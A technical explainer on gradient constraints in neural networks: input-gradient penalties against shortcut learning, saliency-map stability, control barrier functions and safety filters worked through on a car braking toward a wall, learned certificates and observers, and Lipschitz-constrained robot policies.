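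With two classes, the penalised slope is (1 − 2p₁)∇(z₁ − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the class scores. When the network is almost certain, the factor 1 − 2p₁ is close to 1 or −1, so taking logarithms keeps the penalty strong where a penalty on the gradient of the probability itself would be weak. However, the penalty is zero for an example on which the network is exactly undecided.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink irrelevant gradients rather than enlarge relevant ones, because a relevant feature may rightly have a small gradient when the input is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They preferred a soft constraint because an expert's mask may be imprecise. They could not choose λ₁ by the usual method of measuring accuracy on held-out training data, because those data contain the same misleading pattern. They recommend raising λ₁ until the classification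 loss and the gradient penalty are about equal. An error of a factor of ten in λ₁ made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the network's accuracy to chance level.

Their best-known test, Decoy MNIST, uses images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network that scored 96% on the ordinary test images scored 99.6% on the training images with squares but only 55% on the test images with squares. When the mask marked the squares, test accuracy returned to its level on the ordinary images.

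The other test joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either could predict the class. Accuracy averaged 92% over 350 random splits, and fell to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test examples. After training with a penalty on those measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. In both tests the researchers had created the misleading feature themselves, so they knew exactly where to draw the mask.

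Masking a small share of the examples can be enough. In a set of 5 × 5 pixel images, the class could be predicted from the four corners or from three pixels in the top row, and without masks, networks always learned to use the corners. Masking the corners in about 5% of the images made them learn the other rule. Fifty masked images (0.2%) were enough if every training batch included some of them.

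Someone still has to supply the masks. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), a user reviews predictions and their explanations during training, and corrects the explanation when a prediction is right for the wrong reason. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) lists manual annotation as a limitation of earlier methods and takes its guidance from the provenance of synthetic data.

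### Searching for other rules without a mask

When nobody knows which features are irrelevant, Ross and colleagues suggest training several networks that reach their answers differently. They train the first network without a mask, then create a mask that marks every gradient entry at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one. They train the next network with a penalty on the marked entries, add its own largest entries to the mask, and repeat the process until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

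On the 5 × 5 images, the second network used the top row instead of the corners, and the third did no better than chance because no other rule remained. On Decoy MNIST, the second network regained the accuracy achieved on ordinary images without being given any information about the squares. By the last round, some networks were using the squares again. Accuracy on data like the training set does not distinguish the networks, so an expert has to compare them and choose one.

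The search works only if one rule dominates at each step. If training on the cars had produced the weights (0.5, 0.5), the two gradient entries would be equally large and the search would mark both. The next round would penalise shape and colour equally, and (0.5, 0.5) would still be the best fit.

### Fewer candidates, fewer labels

A gradient constraint can also reduce the number of labelled examples a network needs. When Ross and colleagues penalised the gradients at every pixel of the 5 × 5 images except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples. Without the penalty, it needed almost 10,000.

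Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, give a theory of this saving. Training selects a model from a set H of candidates, and a constraint removes some of them. Let H_τ contain the candidates that violate the constraint by at most τ on average. Suppose that, among the models meeting this limit on k sample inputs, h fits n labelled examples best. The k inputs need no labels. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

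error(h) ≤ error(h*) + 2Rₙ(H_{τ+ε}) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/2n).

Here ε accounts for checking the constraint on only k inputs, and h* is the most accurate model in H_{τ−ε}. Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit n random labels. A smaller set fits random labels less well, so a good fit to the real labels is stronger evidence that the model has learned something. But if the expert is mistaken, the constraint may remove every good model and so make error(h*) large.

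For linear models with weight vectors of length at most B, the standard limit on Rₙ is B/√n. If the expert knows the direction of the correct weight vector to within an angle τ, and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions, the limit falls to about B·sin τ/√n. With τ = 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), 100 labels give the same limit as 10,000 labels without the constraint. The total reduction in labels needed is smaller, because the last term of the bound does not depend on the constraint.

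Two-layer ReLU networks need more accurate gradient information. Pukdee and colleagues consider networks with m hidden units whose output weights have absolute values adding up to at most B, and require the gradient to be within τ of the correct one at almost every input. Their bound improves on the standard one only if τ < 2B/(3m). For 100 units and B = 10, τ must be below about 0.067.

The theory concerns new inputs from the same source as the training data. On such inputs, the car models (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) are both perfect. The theory therefore explains why a constraint reduces the number of labels needed, but not why it helps on inputs from outside that source, such as a red Beetle.

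### The approved gradient and the wrong feature

The main objection to the method is that a network can have the approved gradient at every training input and still rely on the wrong feature. For example, the car model could be f(x₁, x₂) = s(x₂), where s is −1 below −0.5, is 1 above 0.5, and rises with slope 2 in between. Two ReLU units can compute this function, and its output depends only on colour. But every training car has x₂ = −1 or x₂ = 1, where s is flat, so the gradient along colour is zero. The model fits all the training labels and incurs no gradient penalty, yet it classifies every red Beetle as a sports car. A linear model cannot fail this way, because its gradient is the same everywhere.

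Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore extend the penalty to a neighbourhood of each training input. They consider all changes of up to size ε to the masked features and penalise the largest gradient along those features. In the car example, a neighbourhood of size 0.6 around x₂ = 1 includes x₂ = 0.4, where the slope is 2, so the model incurs a penalty. A neighbourhood of size 0.3 misses the slope altogether. The exact maximum is impractical to compute for a network, so Ghitu and colleagues estimate it by sampling or by a search, or calculate a guaranteed upper limit. They measured accuracy on the worst-scoring of several groups of test examples:

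| Data | Ordinary training | 2017 penalty | Neighbourhood, search | Neighbourhood, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with decoy squares | 22.4% | 85.4% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Skin images with decoys | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Film reviews with decoys | 0.1% | 64.7% | 83.0% | not tested |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 51.7% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plants | 52.5% | 64.8% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

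The 2017 penalty improved on ordinary training on every data set, but its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points on the reviews and the plants. On the skin lesions, it also reduced average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%, and Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to the relevant features as well as the masked ones. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) had already reported that training a network to keep its predictions when irrelevant features change generally matched or beat gradient penalties, and improved worst-group accuracy by 3–10% on two real data sets.

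Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found less encouraging results. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in training but has nothing to do with the clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. It matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images and was random in the main test. Two of their methods constrained the gradient, either by penalising it outside the garment or by pushing the whole gradient map towards the garment's outline. These methods raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training the network on pictures with everything but the garment removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Dembinsky and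 colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the test with random shortcuts, so the results may overstate even these gains.

It was also mainly the gradient-based maps that improved. Maps made by hiding parts of the picture improved less, and less consistently, as expected if training had changed the gradient more than the behaviour. In one case, a combination of methods made the network more accurate and less dependent on the coloured square, but its new maps were worse at predicting which pixels affected the output. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the maps had shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour had. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise it.

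The two sets of results are hard to compare directly. In the decoy digits, the square always revealed the answer, so ordinary training left a very large error to correct. Dembinsky and colleagues included weaker shortcuts and averaged over all test images rather than reporting the worst group. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, also found that the outcome depends on the design and strength of the explanation loss. A gradient penalty is most promising against a strong shortcut that someone has located precisely, but only a separate test of behaviour can show whether it worked.

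### Tests on changed data

The simplest such test breaks the link between the shortcut and the class, as the random grey squares do. A more specific test uses images of the object without the shortcut and images of the shortcut without the object. Dembinsky and colleagues subtract the accuracy on the shortcut-only images from the accuracy on the object-only images. A network that has stopped using the shortcut should do no better than chance on the shortcut-only images. The car model s(x₂) would fail both tests, because it would misclassify every red Beetle and would classify every training car correctly from its colour alone.

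Looking at more saliency maps is a poor substitute for these tests. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to tell sheep from cows using training pictures in which every sheep picture had a red square in one corner. The test pictures had no squares, so a Grad-CAM map of a misclassified test picture could not show what had gone wrong. The researchers found the cause by tracing which training pictures had most influenced the prediction, and these were mostly pictures of sheep with red squares.

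The developer should also measure accuracy on unchanged data. Viviano and colleagues, cited by Dembinsky and colleagues, found that constraints on attributions can help when the data change but do harm otherwise. A network that stops using a shortcut will lose some accuracy wherever the shortcut still works, so a small loss there may mean the correction worked. None of these tests can target a shortcut nobody has thought of.

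### Curvature and the stability of explanations

An explanation is also hard to use if it changes completely between two almost identical inputs. For a smooth network, the change in the gradient is limited by curvature times distance:

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ M‖x′ − x‖,

where M is the largest curvature in any direction along the line between the two inputs. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive M for a single unit f(x) = H(w · x), whose gradient is H′(w · x)w. Moving the input by a distance r changes w · x by at most ‖w‖r. The slope H′ therefore changes by at most max|H″|·‖w‖r, and multiplying by w gives M = max|H″|·‖w‖².

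The smooth version of ReLU from the previous section, with β = 0.9, has a maximum curvature of β/4 = 0.225. With a weight vector of length 2, M = 0.225 × 4 = 0.9, so the gradients at two inputs 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.09. With an ordinary ReLU, the gradients at two inputs can differ by 2, the full length of the weight vector, however close together the inputs are. Changes in Integrated Gradients have a similar limit, which also depends on the slope of H and the distance to the baseline.

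*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) compares explanations for two people in COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. Their records differ only in a variable for race. Training with a gradient penalty made the two explanations more consistent with each other.

However, a stable explanation may describe a bad rule. The car model with weights (0.5, 0.5) has no curvature, so its explanation never changes, but it cannot classify the Beetle.

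Bhusal and colleagues tested whether training could make the maps of image classifiers more stable. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, and with adversarial training of a network that also blurs its feature maps after an early layer. The results for plain gradient maps were:

| Images | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Change relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
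| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| Photographs (ImageNette) | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

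Sparsity is higher when a map concentrates on fewer pixels. The last column measures how much a map changes relative to how much the class scores change, and lower is better. Adversarial training made the maps sparser and also steadier under added noise, and blurring made them steadier still. But adversarial training worsened the last measure, and blurring only partly undid this, improving it by just 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The measure is hard to interpret because it can get worse just from adversarial training making the scores change less.

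Bhusal and colleagues then showed maps for clothing and CIFAR-10 pictures to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 with maps from ordinary networks, 3.08 with maps from adversarially trained ones and 3.14 when blurring was added. Yet the adversarially trained networks, with or without blurring, were about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones. The study did not test whether the maps helped the students spot mistakes.

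### When someone acts on the explanation

An error in a network's explanations does no harm by itself if nobody uses them, and the developer can concentrate on testing the outputs. The gradient matters for safety when someone bases a decision on it. Accuracy tests cannot show that the explanations are safe to act on, because someone can alter a network's explanations without changing its predictions.

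Ross describes a system that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true of the records, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The rule may therefore correctly predict outcomes for patients who receive the usual care, but a doctor who used it to decide who could go home would endanger patients with asthma.

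For that use, a developer could require that the predicted risk never falls as the asthma input rises from 0 to 1, whatever the patient's other measurements. A penalty on the training examples would make violations rarer, but the doctor needs the condition to hold for new patients too. Even a guarantee would determine only the direction of the effect. The records contain little information about how patients with asthma fare without intensive care, so the developer cannot use them to estimate how much higher the risk should be.

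## Why does a proof of safe control depend on a gradient?

In the asthma example, a doctor reviews the network's output before making a decision. In many controllers for cars and robots, software decides which actions to allow without human review. It does this by computing the gradient of a function of the machine's state hundreds of times a second. The proof that the machine stays safe depends on that gradient satisfying a condition.

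### The barrier condition

The state x is a list of numbers that describes a machine at one moment. For a car approaching a wall, it could be the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The state of many machines changes at the rate

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the action, f(x) is the change that happens without any action, and g(x) gives the effect of the action. If u is the car's braking in m/s², the distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed shrinks at the rate u, so f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, −1).

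The safe set contains every acceptable state, here those with d ≥ 0. Being in the safe set now does not mean that the car can stay there. At 30 m/s and one metre from the wall, a collision is certain. A control barrier function B therefore marks out a smaller set. It is non-negative only on safe states, and some allowed action can always keep it from becoming negative. By the chain rule, B changes over time at the rate

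dB/dt = ∇B·f + ∇B·g·u.

The barrier condition requires that, at every state where B ≥ 0,

∇B·f + max over u of ∇B·g·u + α(B) ≥ 0.

The maximum is over the actions the machine can perform, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(B) = γB with γ > 0. The condition means that some action achieves dB/dt ≥ −α(B). Where B = 0, this action stops B from falling. Where B is positive, B may fall, but with α(B) = γB it falls no faster than γB. Even at that maximum rate, B equals its starting value times exp(−γt), which never reaches zero. A machine that starts with B ≥ 0 and always takes such an action therefore stays safe.

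Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the argument to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system without control inputs stays in a safe set B ≥ 0 exactly when dB/dt ≥ 0 along its edge. They add that the gradient of B must not be zero on the edge. Suppose the safe set is x ≥ 0 and x falls at the constant rate dx/dt = −1. The function B = x³ has slope 3x², so dB/dt = −3x². The barrier condition dB/dt ≥ −α(B) then holds at every safe state with α(B) = 3B^(2/3), yet x still passes through zero and leaves the safe set. The condition fails to rule this out because the slope of B is zero at the edge, which makes dB/dt zero there however fast x is moving.

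### A car approaching a wall

One way to construct a barrier function, which Ames and colleagues describe, starts from an evasive manoeuvre. B is the lowest value that the measure of safety reaches if the machine performs the manoeuvre from now on. If the car can brake at up to 5 m/s², it stops within v²/(2·5) metres, so

B = d − v²/10.

The gradient is (1, −v/5), which gives dB/dt = −v + (v/5)u. Full braking makes this zero, so the barrier condition holds wherever B ≥ 0. With α(B) = B, a car travelling at 10 m/s must brake at least this hard:

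| Distance to the wall | B | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 | none |
| 15 m | 5 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 | 4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |

The table also shows the purpose of α(B). Earlier versions of the method required dB/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, which Ames and colleagues call stronger than necessary. Under that requirement, a moving car would have to brake at 5 m/s² even a kilometre from the wall.

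### The safety filter and the Lyapunov condition

A safety filter takes the action k that some other controller proposes and replaces it, if necessary, with the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition. The other controller can be a neural network with no guarantees of its own. Because ∇B·f and ∇B·g are just numbers once the state is known, the condition is linear in u and the filter can find the nearest action quickly. If there are no limits on u, the answer is

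u = k + (∇B·g)ᵀ · max(0, s)/‖∇B·g‖²,

where s = −(∇B·f + ∇B·g·k + α(B)) is the amount by which k falls short. At 15 m and 10 m/s, suppose the controller proposes braking at 1 m/s². Then s = −(−10 + 2 + 5) = 3 and ∇B·g = 2, so the filter changes the action to 1 + 2·3/4 = 2.5 m/s², as in the table.

The formula fails if ∇B·g = 0. This happens if a developer uses B = d, because braking changes the speed at once but the distance only later. For such cases, Ames and colleagues impose a condition on a higher time derivative of B. They used this condition in simulation to make a two-legged robot place its feet on stepping stones.

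A machine usually has a goal as well as a safety requirement. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. The matching condition is

∇V·f + min over u of ∇V·g·u + cV ≤ 0,

with c > 0. If the controller always takes an action that satisfies it, V shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ct) and the machine settles at its target. The Lyapunov condition requires constant progress, while the barrier condition allows any movement that does not leave the set too quickly.

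Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined a Lyapunov condition with a barrier condition for a cruise control that should hold 22 m/s but keep at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. The Lyapunov function is V = (v − 22)² and the barrier function is B = D − 1.8v, where v is the car's speed and D is the gap. The two conditions conflict when the car in front is slow, so the controller may violate the Lyapunov condition with a penalty but must satisfy the barrier condition. In simulation, the car reached 22 m/s while the gap allowed it, then slowed to match the car in front.

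### The right value with the wrong slope

At 10 m from the wall and 10 m/s, B is zero and the car must brake fully. Suppose a learned B has the correct value at this state, but its slope along v is −v/4 instead of −v/5. The filter computes dB/dt as −10 + 2.5u and accepts braking at 4 m/s². The true rate is −10 + 2·4 = −2, so the true B falls below zero. After a tenth of a second, the car is 9.02 m from the wall and travelling at 9.6 m/s, and it needs 9.22 m to stop. Full braking from then on only keeps B constant, so the car still hits the wall at 1.4 m/s.

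If the error is in the other direction, with a slope of −v/6, the filter requires braking at 6 m/s², which the car cannot do. No action then satisfies the condition, although braking at 5 m/s² would have been safe.

The slope −v/4 is dangerous here because it is combined with the value zero. The function d − v²/8 has the same slope everywhere, but it is a valid barrier function because it reserves enough distance for the car to stop when braking at 4 m/s². Its value at 10 m and 10 m/s is −2.5, so a filter that uses it would have started braking earlier. The function d − v²/8 + 2.5 has the same slope but equals zero at this state. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², this function stays at zero until the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

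The learned gradient therefore has to satisfy the barrier condition together with the function's own values, but it doesn't have to match any particular correct gradient. The function must also be negative on every unsafe state. For example, d − v²/8 + 2.5 meets the barrier condition everywhere but fails this second requirement, because it equals 1.5 for a stationary car one metre beyond the wall. Any smooth function that lets the car brake too gently must fail one of the requirements at some state, since otherwise the proof would apply and the car would stop in time. That state may be far from the one where the car braked too gently, so a developer has to check the whole region.

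### Learning a barrier function

The car's barrier function follows from a formula for stopping distance, but engineers have no such formula for most machines. An established alternative is to write B as a polynomial and find its coefficients by sum-of-squares programming, which proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. This method requires polynomial dynamics and takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. A polynomial of degree 6 in 14 variables has 38,760 coefficients. In a network with 14 inputs and 64 units per layer, the first layer has 14 × 64 = 896 weights and each further layer has about 4,000. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) gives this slower growth as a reason for using networks. It covers both learned barrier functions and learned Lyapunov functions, which it calls neural certificates.

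Training needs no human labels beyond a definition of which states are safe. The developer samples many states, computes ∇B by automatic differentiation and minimises a sum of three averages:

- max(0, −B) over the safe samples, which raises B where it should be non-negative;
- max(0, B) over the unsafe samples, which lowers B where it should be negative;
- max(0, −(∇B·f + max over u of ∇B·g·u + α(B))) over all samples, which reduces violations of the barrier condition.

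Each average has its own weight in the sum. If the safe samples include the car at one metre and 30 m/s, the averages conflict, because no function can be non-negative there and also meet the other requirements. The developer has to leave out such states or accept some remaining error.

Dawson and colleagues demonstrate this kind of training on a satellite that must stay neither too close to nor too far from another satellite. The state has six dimensions, and the network has two hidden layers of 256 units. They replaced the last average with the amount by which a safety filter had to relax the barrier condition at each sample. They sampled 100,000 states, about as many as a grid with seven points along each dimension. They warn that even a loss of zero is only statistical evidence that the function is valid, because the gradient can still be wrong between samples.

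Counterexample-guided training adds a verifier, a program that searches a whole region for a state where a requirement fails. The developer adds any such state to the training samples, retrains the network and repeats the search. For the function d − v²/8 + 2.5, the verifier could return a state with the car one metre beyond the wall, and retraining would then lower the function's value there. This concentrates samples where the network is wrong, which random sampling may miss. If the verifier proves that no counterexample remains, the result is a hard constraint over the region, but the process may never reach that point.

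According to Dawson and colleagues, Chang, Roohi and Gao were the first to train a controller and a Lyapunov function together in this way, in 2019. They could prove stability over a larger region than with a fixed standard controller or sum-of-squares programming. The verifier limited the size of the networks, and one method in the survey worked with only 16 units. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues have since verified much larger networks by bounding their gradients over whole regions (*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, 2025). Their method also produces counterexamples, but they did not use these for training.

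### When the model of the machine is wrong

The proof concerns the modelled machine. If the real state changes at a rate that differs from the model by Δ, then

dB/dt = ∇B·f + ∇B·g·u + ∇B·Δ.

Suppose the road is wet and the car brakes at only 4 m/s² when the filter commands 5. Then Δ = (0, 1), and at 10 m/s the error ∇B·Δ is −2. B falls just as fast as it did with the wrong slope, even though the gradient is now correct.

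If the developer knows that Δ is never longer than ε, the error is at most ‖∇B‖ε, and the developer can tighten the filter's condition by that amount. The machine then needs enough strength to satisfy the stricter condition. Another approach is to learn the error from data. Dawson and colleagues describe work by Choi, Castañeda and others, who trained a network to estimate such errors for a simulated walking robot with a 14-dimensional state. The controller adapted successfully after the researchers changed the mass and inertia of the robot's limbs.

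Some barrier functions can also help the machine recover from small errors. If the barrier condition holds outside the set as well, B must rise wherever it is negative, so the machine returns to the set. Ames and colleagues consider this valuable in practice, and *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses how barrier functions tolerate changes to the model. The car lacks this protection because it cannot brake hard enough to make B rise.

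### Limited actuators and competing requirements

The barrier condition takes its maximum over actions the machine can perform, but a designer can easily choose B without considering those limits. In the cruise-control simulation, the function D − 1.8v made the car exceed the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking. Ames, Xu and colleagues then derived barrier functions that account for the available force. To keep a car in its lane, they used d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the edge of the lane, v is the sideways speed and a is the maximum sideways acceleration. This has the same form as d − v²/10.

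Two valid barrier functions can conflict. If a wall ahead requires braking at 5 m/s² or more, and a lorry close behind requires braking at 3 m/s² or less, no action satisfies both. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, give tests for whether a filter will have an allowed action throughout a region. The tests apply to machines with linear dynamics and safety limits that are linear in the state. They don't cover the car because, although its dynamics are linear, its barrier function contains v².

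### A gradient at every state

The proof also assumes that B has a gradient at every state, but a ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks. Suppose a learned B has a kink at 10 m/s, and its slope along v is −2 just below this speed and −2.5 just above it. If the software returns −2.5 at the kink, the filter accepts braking at 4 m/s². But braking slows the car to speeds where the slope is −2, so B falls.

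Dawson and colleagues recommend smooth units such as tanh when time is continuous. If the proof compares the values of B at successive time steps, it needs no gradient, so a ReLU network is acceptable. But smooth units have made verification harder. Vertovec and colleagues note that one fast type of verifier had worked only for ReLU barrier functions, whose gradients are easier to compute. They extended it to other units and chose tanh for their experiments because it consistently gave the largest sets that the machine could stay in.

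### Measurement errors and learned observers

A filter evaluates B and its gradient at the measured state, which may differ from the true one. Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, but its sensor reports 9.5 m/s. The filter computes B as 0.975 instead of 0. With α(B) = B, it accepts braking at about 4.5 m/s², which is too little. To first order, the error in B is its gradient times the measurement error, so a steeper barrier function needs a more accurate sensor.

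Dawson and colleagues describe a stricter barrier condition, derived by Dean and colleagues, that keeps the system safe if the measurement error stays within a known limit. The condition uses the Lipschitz constants of B and of the terms in dB/dt. Someone still has to establish the limit, which is difficult when the sensors measure only part of the state.

An observer is a program that estimates a machine's full state from partial measurements, for example by inferring speed from a series of distance readings. Classical designs need a model of the machine. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, learn the model, the observer and a proof of its accuracy together. Their observer predicts the next state with the learned model and corrects the prediction when it differs from the sensor readings.

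The proof uses a Lyapunov function V(z₁, z₂) of two estimates, which is zero only when they agree and is otherwise at least ε|z₁ − z₂|². If both estimates receive the same actions and measurements, the condition on ∇V makes V shrink at least as fast as exp(−at). Treating the true state as one of the two estimates gives a limit on the error. If the observer knows the action exactly, then

|x − z| ≤ √(V₀/ε)·exp(−at/2) + √(ρ/(aε))·m + √(Δ/(aε)).

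Here V₀ is the starting value of V, m is the largest measurement error, and ρ is a constant that the developer chooses. Δ combines the errors of the learned parts, each multiplied by the largest gradient of V. In one experiment, Bae and colleagues used a = 1, ε = 0.2 and ρ = 2. With these values, a measurement error of 0.1 adds at most √10 × 0.1, or about 0.32, to the error in the estimate, and a Δ of only 0.02 can add as much.

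Bae and colleagues impose the condition on ∇V as a hard constraint by shifting the corrections along ∇V until it holds. This works only where ∇V is not zero, so they also penalise small gradients during training. The shifted corrections depend on both estimates, but an observer in operation has only one. They therefore train another network to approximate the corrections, and Δ includes the approximation error.

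The method was tested on three simulated systems, including the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three variables, of which the observer measured one. On the Lorenz system, the root-mean-square error after the first second was 0.98, compared with 1.65 for an earlier learned observer. With noisy measurements, the advantage almost disappeared: the errors were 2.48 and 2.59.

The method works without a known model, but it still needs a known limit on the model's error. Δ depends on the largest error anywhere in the region, which finitely many samples cannot determine without a further assumption about the system. The training data also contained complete states and their rates of change, so building such an observer for a real machine would require measuring its full state, at least during training. None of the three simulations used the estimates to control the system, so they do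 not show how well a safety filter would work with those estimates.

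## Why does a network's slope matter when its output feeds back into its input?

A safety filter can overrule a policy's action, but much of the time the policy steers the machine. Each action changes the state, and the new state is the policy's next input. If something pushes the machine slightly off course, the policy's slope determines how strongly the policy corrects the deviation. Too weak a correction lets the deviation grow, and too strong a correction makes the machine overshoot.

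### The feedback gain is a gradient

Control engineers often analyse a machine near an operating point, a state x* where it should stay, such as a robot standing upright. Suppose the state changes at the rate dx/dt = F(x, u), and the policy's action at x* holds the machine still. For a small deviation z = x − x*, the policy changes its action by about Kz, where K is the policy's Jacobian at x*. The deviation therefore changes at the rate

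dz/dt ≈ (A + BK)z.

The matrix A contains F's slopes along the state, and the matrix B (unrelated to the barrier functions above) contains F's slopes along the action.

K is the feedback gain of classical control theory. An engineer designing a linear controller chooses K directly, whereas a network's K results from training. In both cases, the eigenvalues of A + BK determine how small deviations change over time. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some direction z satisfies (A + BK)z = λz, and a deviation in that direction changes as exp(λt). All small deviations die out if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, but some grow if any eigenvalue has a positive real part.

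For example, suppose a policy sets the acceleration of a trolley to k₁p + k₂v, where p is the distance from the target and v is the speed. The trolley settles at the target exactly when both slopes are negative. A negative k₁ acts like a spring that pulls the trolley back, and a negative k₂ acts like friction. With k₁ = −4 and k₂ = 0, the eigenvalues are ±2i, so the trolley swings back and forth forever.

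### A band of safe slopes

Consider a machine with one state variable that drifts away from its target at x = 0, faster the further away it is:

dx/dt = x + u, with u = π(x) and π(0) = 0.

Near the target, dx/dt ≈ (1 + π′(0))x, so the machine is stable if π′(0) is below −1. Now suppose a computer updates the loop every 0.1 s by the forward Euler method, which adds the current rate of change times the length of the step. Each update gives

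new x ≈ x + 0.1(x + π′(0)x) = (1.1 + 0.1π′(0))x.

The deviation shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires π′(0) to lie between −21 and −1. The last column of the table gives the largest error in x that can persist under a linear policy when the sensor is wrong by up to 0.1.

| Slope π′(0) | Factor per update | Effect on a small deviation | Lasting error from the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
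| −0.5 | 1.05 | Grows | Unlimited |
| −2 | 0.9 | Shrinks slowly | 0.2 |
| −6 | 0.5 | Halves at each update | 0.12 |
| −11 | 0 | Vanishes in one update | 0.11 |
| −20 | −0.9 | Overshoots each time, shrinks slowly | 2 |
| −22 | −1.1 | Overshoots each time, grows | Unlimited |

The requirement −21 < π′(0) < −1 is a two-sided gradient constraint. A policy with a Lipschitz constant below 21 satisfies the lower bound but may violate the upper bound. For example, the policy π(x) = 0 has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but every deviation grows under it.

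The acceptable slope also depends on the hardware. Updating every 0.01 s instead of every 0.1 s would change the lower limit from −21 to −201. In a real machine, the state keeps moving between updates while the action stays fixed, and the limit for 0.1 s is then about −20.0.

### What a Lipschitz bound buys and what it costs

If a policy has Lipschitz constant L, a sensor error of size e changes its action by at most Le. From one update to the next, the action changes by at most L times the change in the measured state, which limits jitter. If the state stays within a distance r of the operating point, the action stays within Lr of its value there, so a developer can check that the motors are strong enough.

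Without such a bound, policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) often produce very different actions in nearly identical states. Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, attribute this to the policy network's high Lipschitz constant and warn that the erratic actions wear out mechanical parts and create safety hazards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ODE-based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, identify rapidly varying noise in the input as a second cause.

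A gentler slope makes the machine respond more slowly. In the example, reducing a deviation to a tenth of its size takes 22 updates with a slope of −2 and 4 with a slope of −6. A sensor error of 0.1 immediately changes the action by 0.2 with the gentler slope and by 0.6 with the steeper one. Yet the lasting error in x can be larger with the gentler slope, because the machine takes longer to recover from each wrong action.

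### Walking robots

Simulated motors can often deliver any force instantly, so a policy can score well in simulation with abrupt actions that a real motor cannot follow. Developers usually counter this by rewarding smooth motion or by passing the actions through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, penalised the policy's gradient instead. During training, their policy draws its action a at random from a distribution π(a | s) that depends on its input s. The penalty is the average of

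‖∇ₛ log π(a | s)‖².

If the distribution is a bell curve with the same fixed width σ for each action, this average equals the sum of the squared entries of the mean action's Jacobian, divided by σ². The penalty therefore directly shrinks the feedback gain.

Chen and colleagues began with a limit on the largest gradient at any state. That maximum is impractical to compute, so they replaced it with an average over the states the simulated robots visited. They then replaced the limit with a penalty of fixed weight. Despite the name "Lipschitz-constrained", this is a soft constraint, and a steep slope at a rarely visited state adds little to the penalty.

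The table gives their simulation results, averaged over three training runs. Jitter is the size of the third time derivative of the action, and task return measures how well the robot followed commands to walk and turn.

| Training | Action jitter | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 24.98 |
| Rewards for smooth motion | 5.74 | 26.56 |
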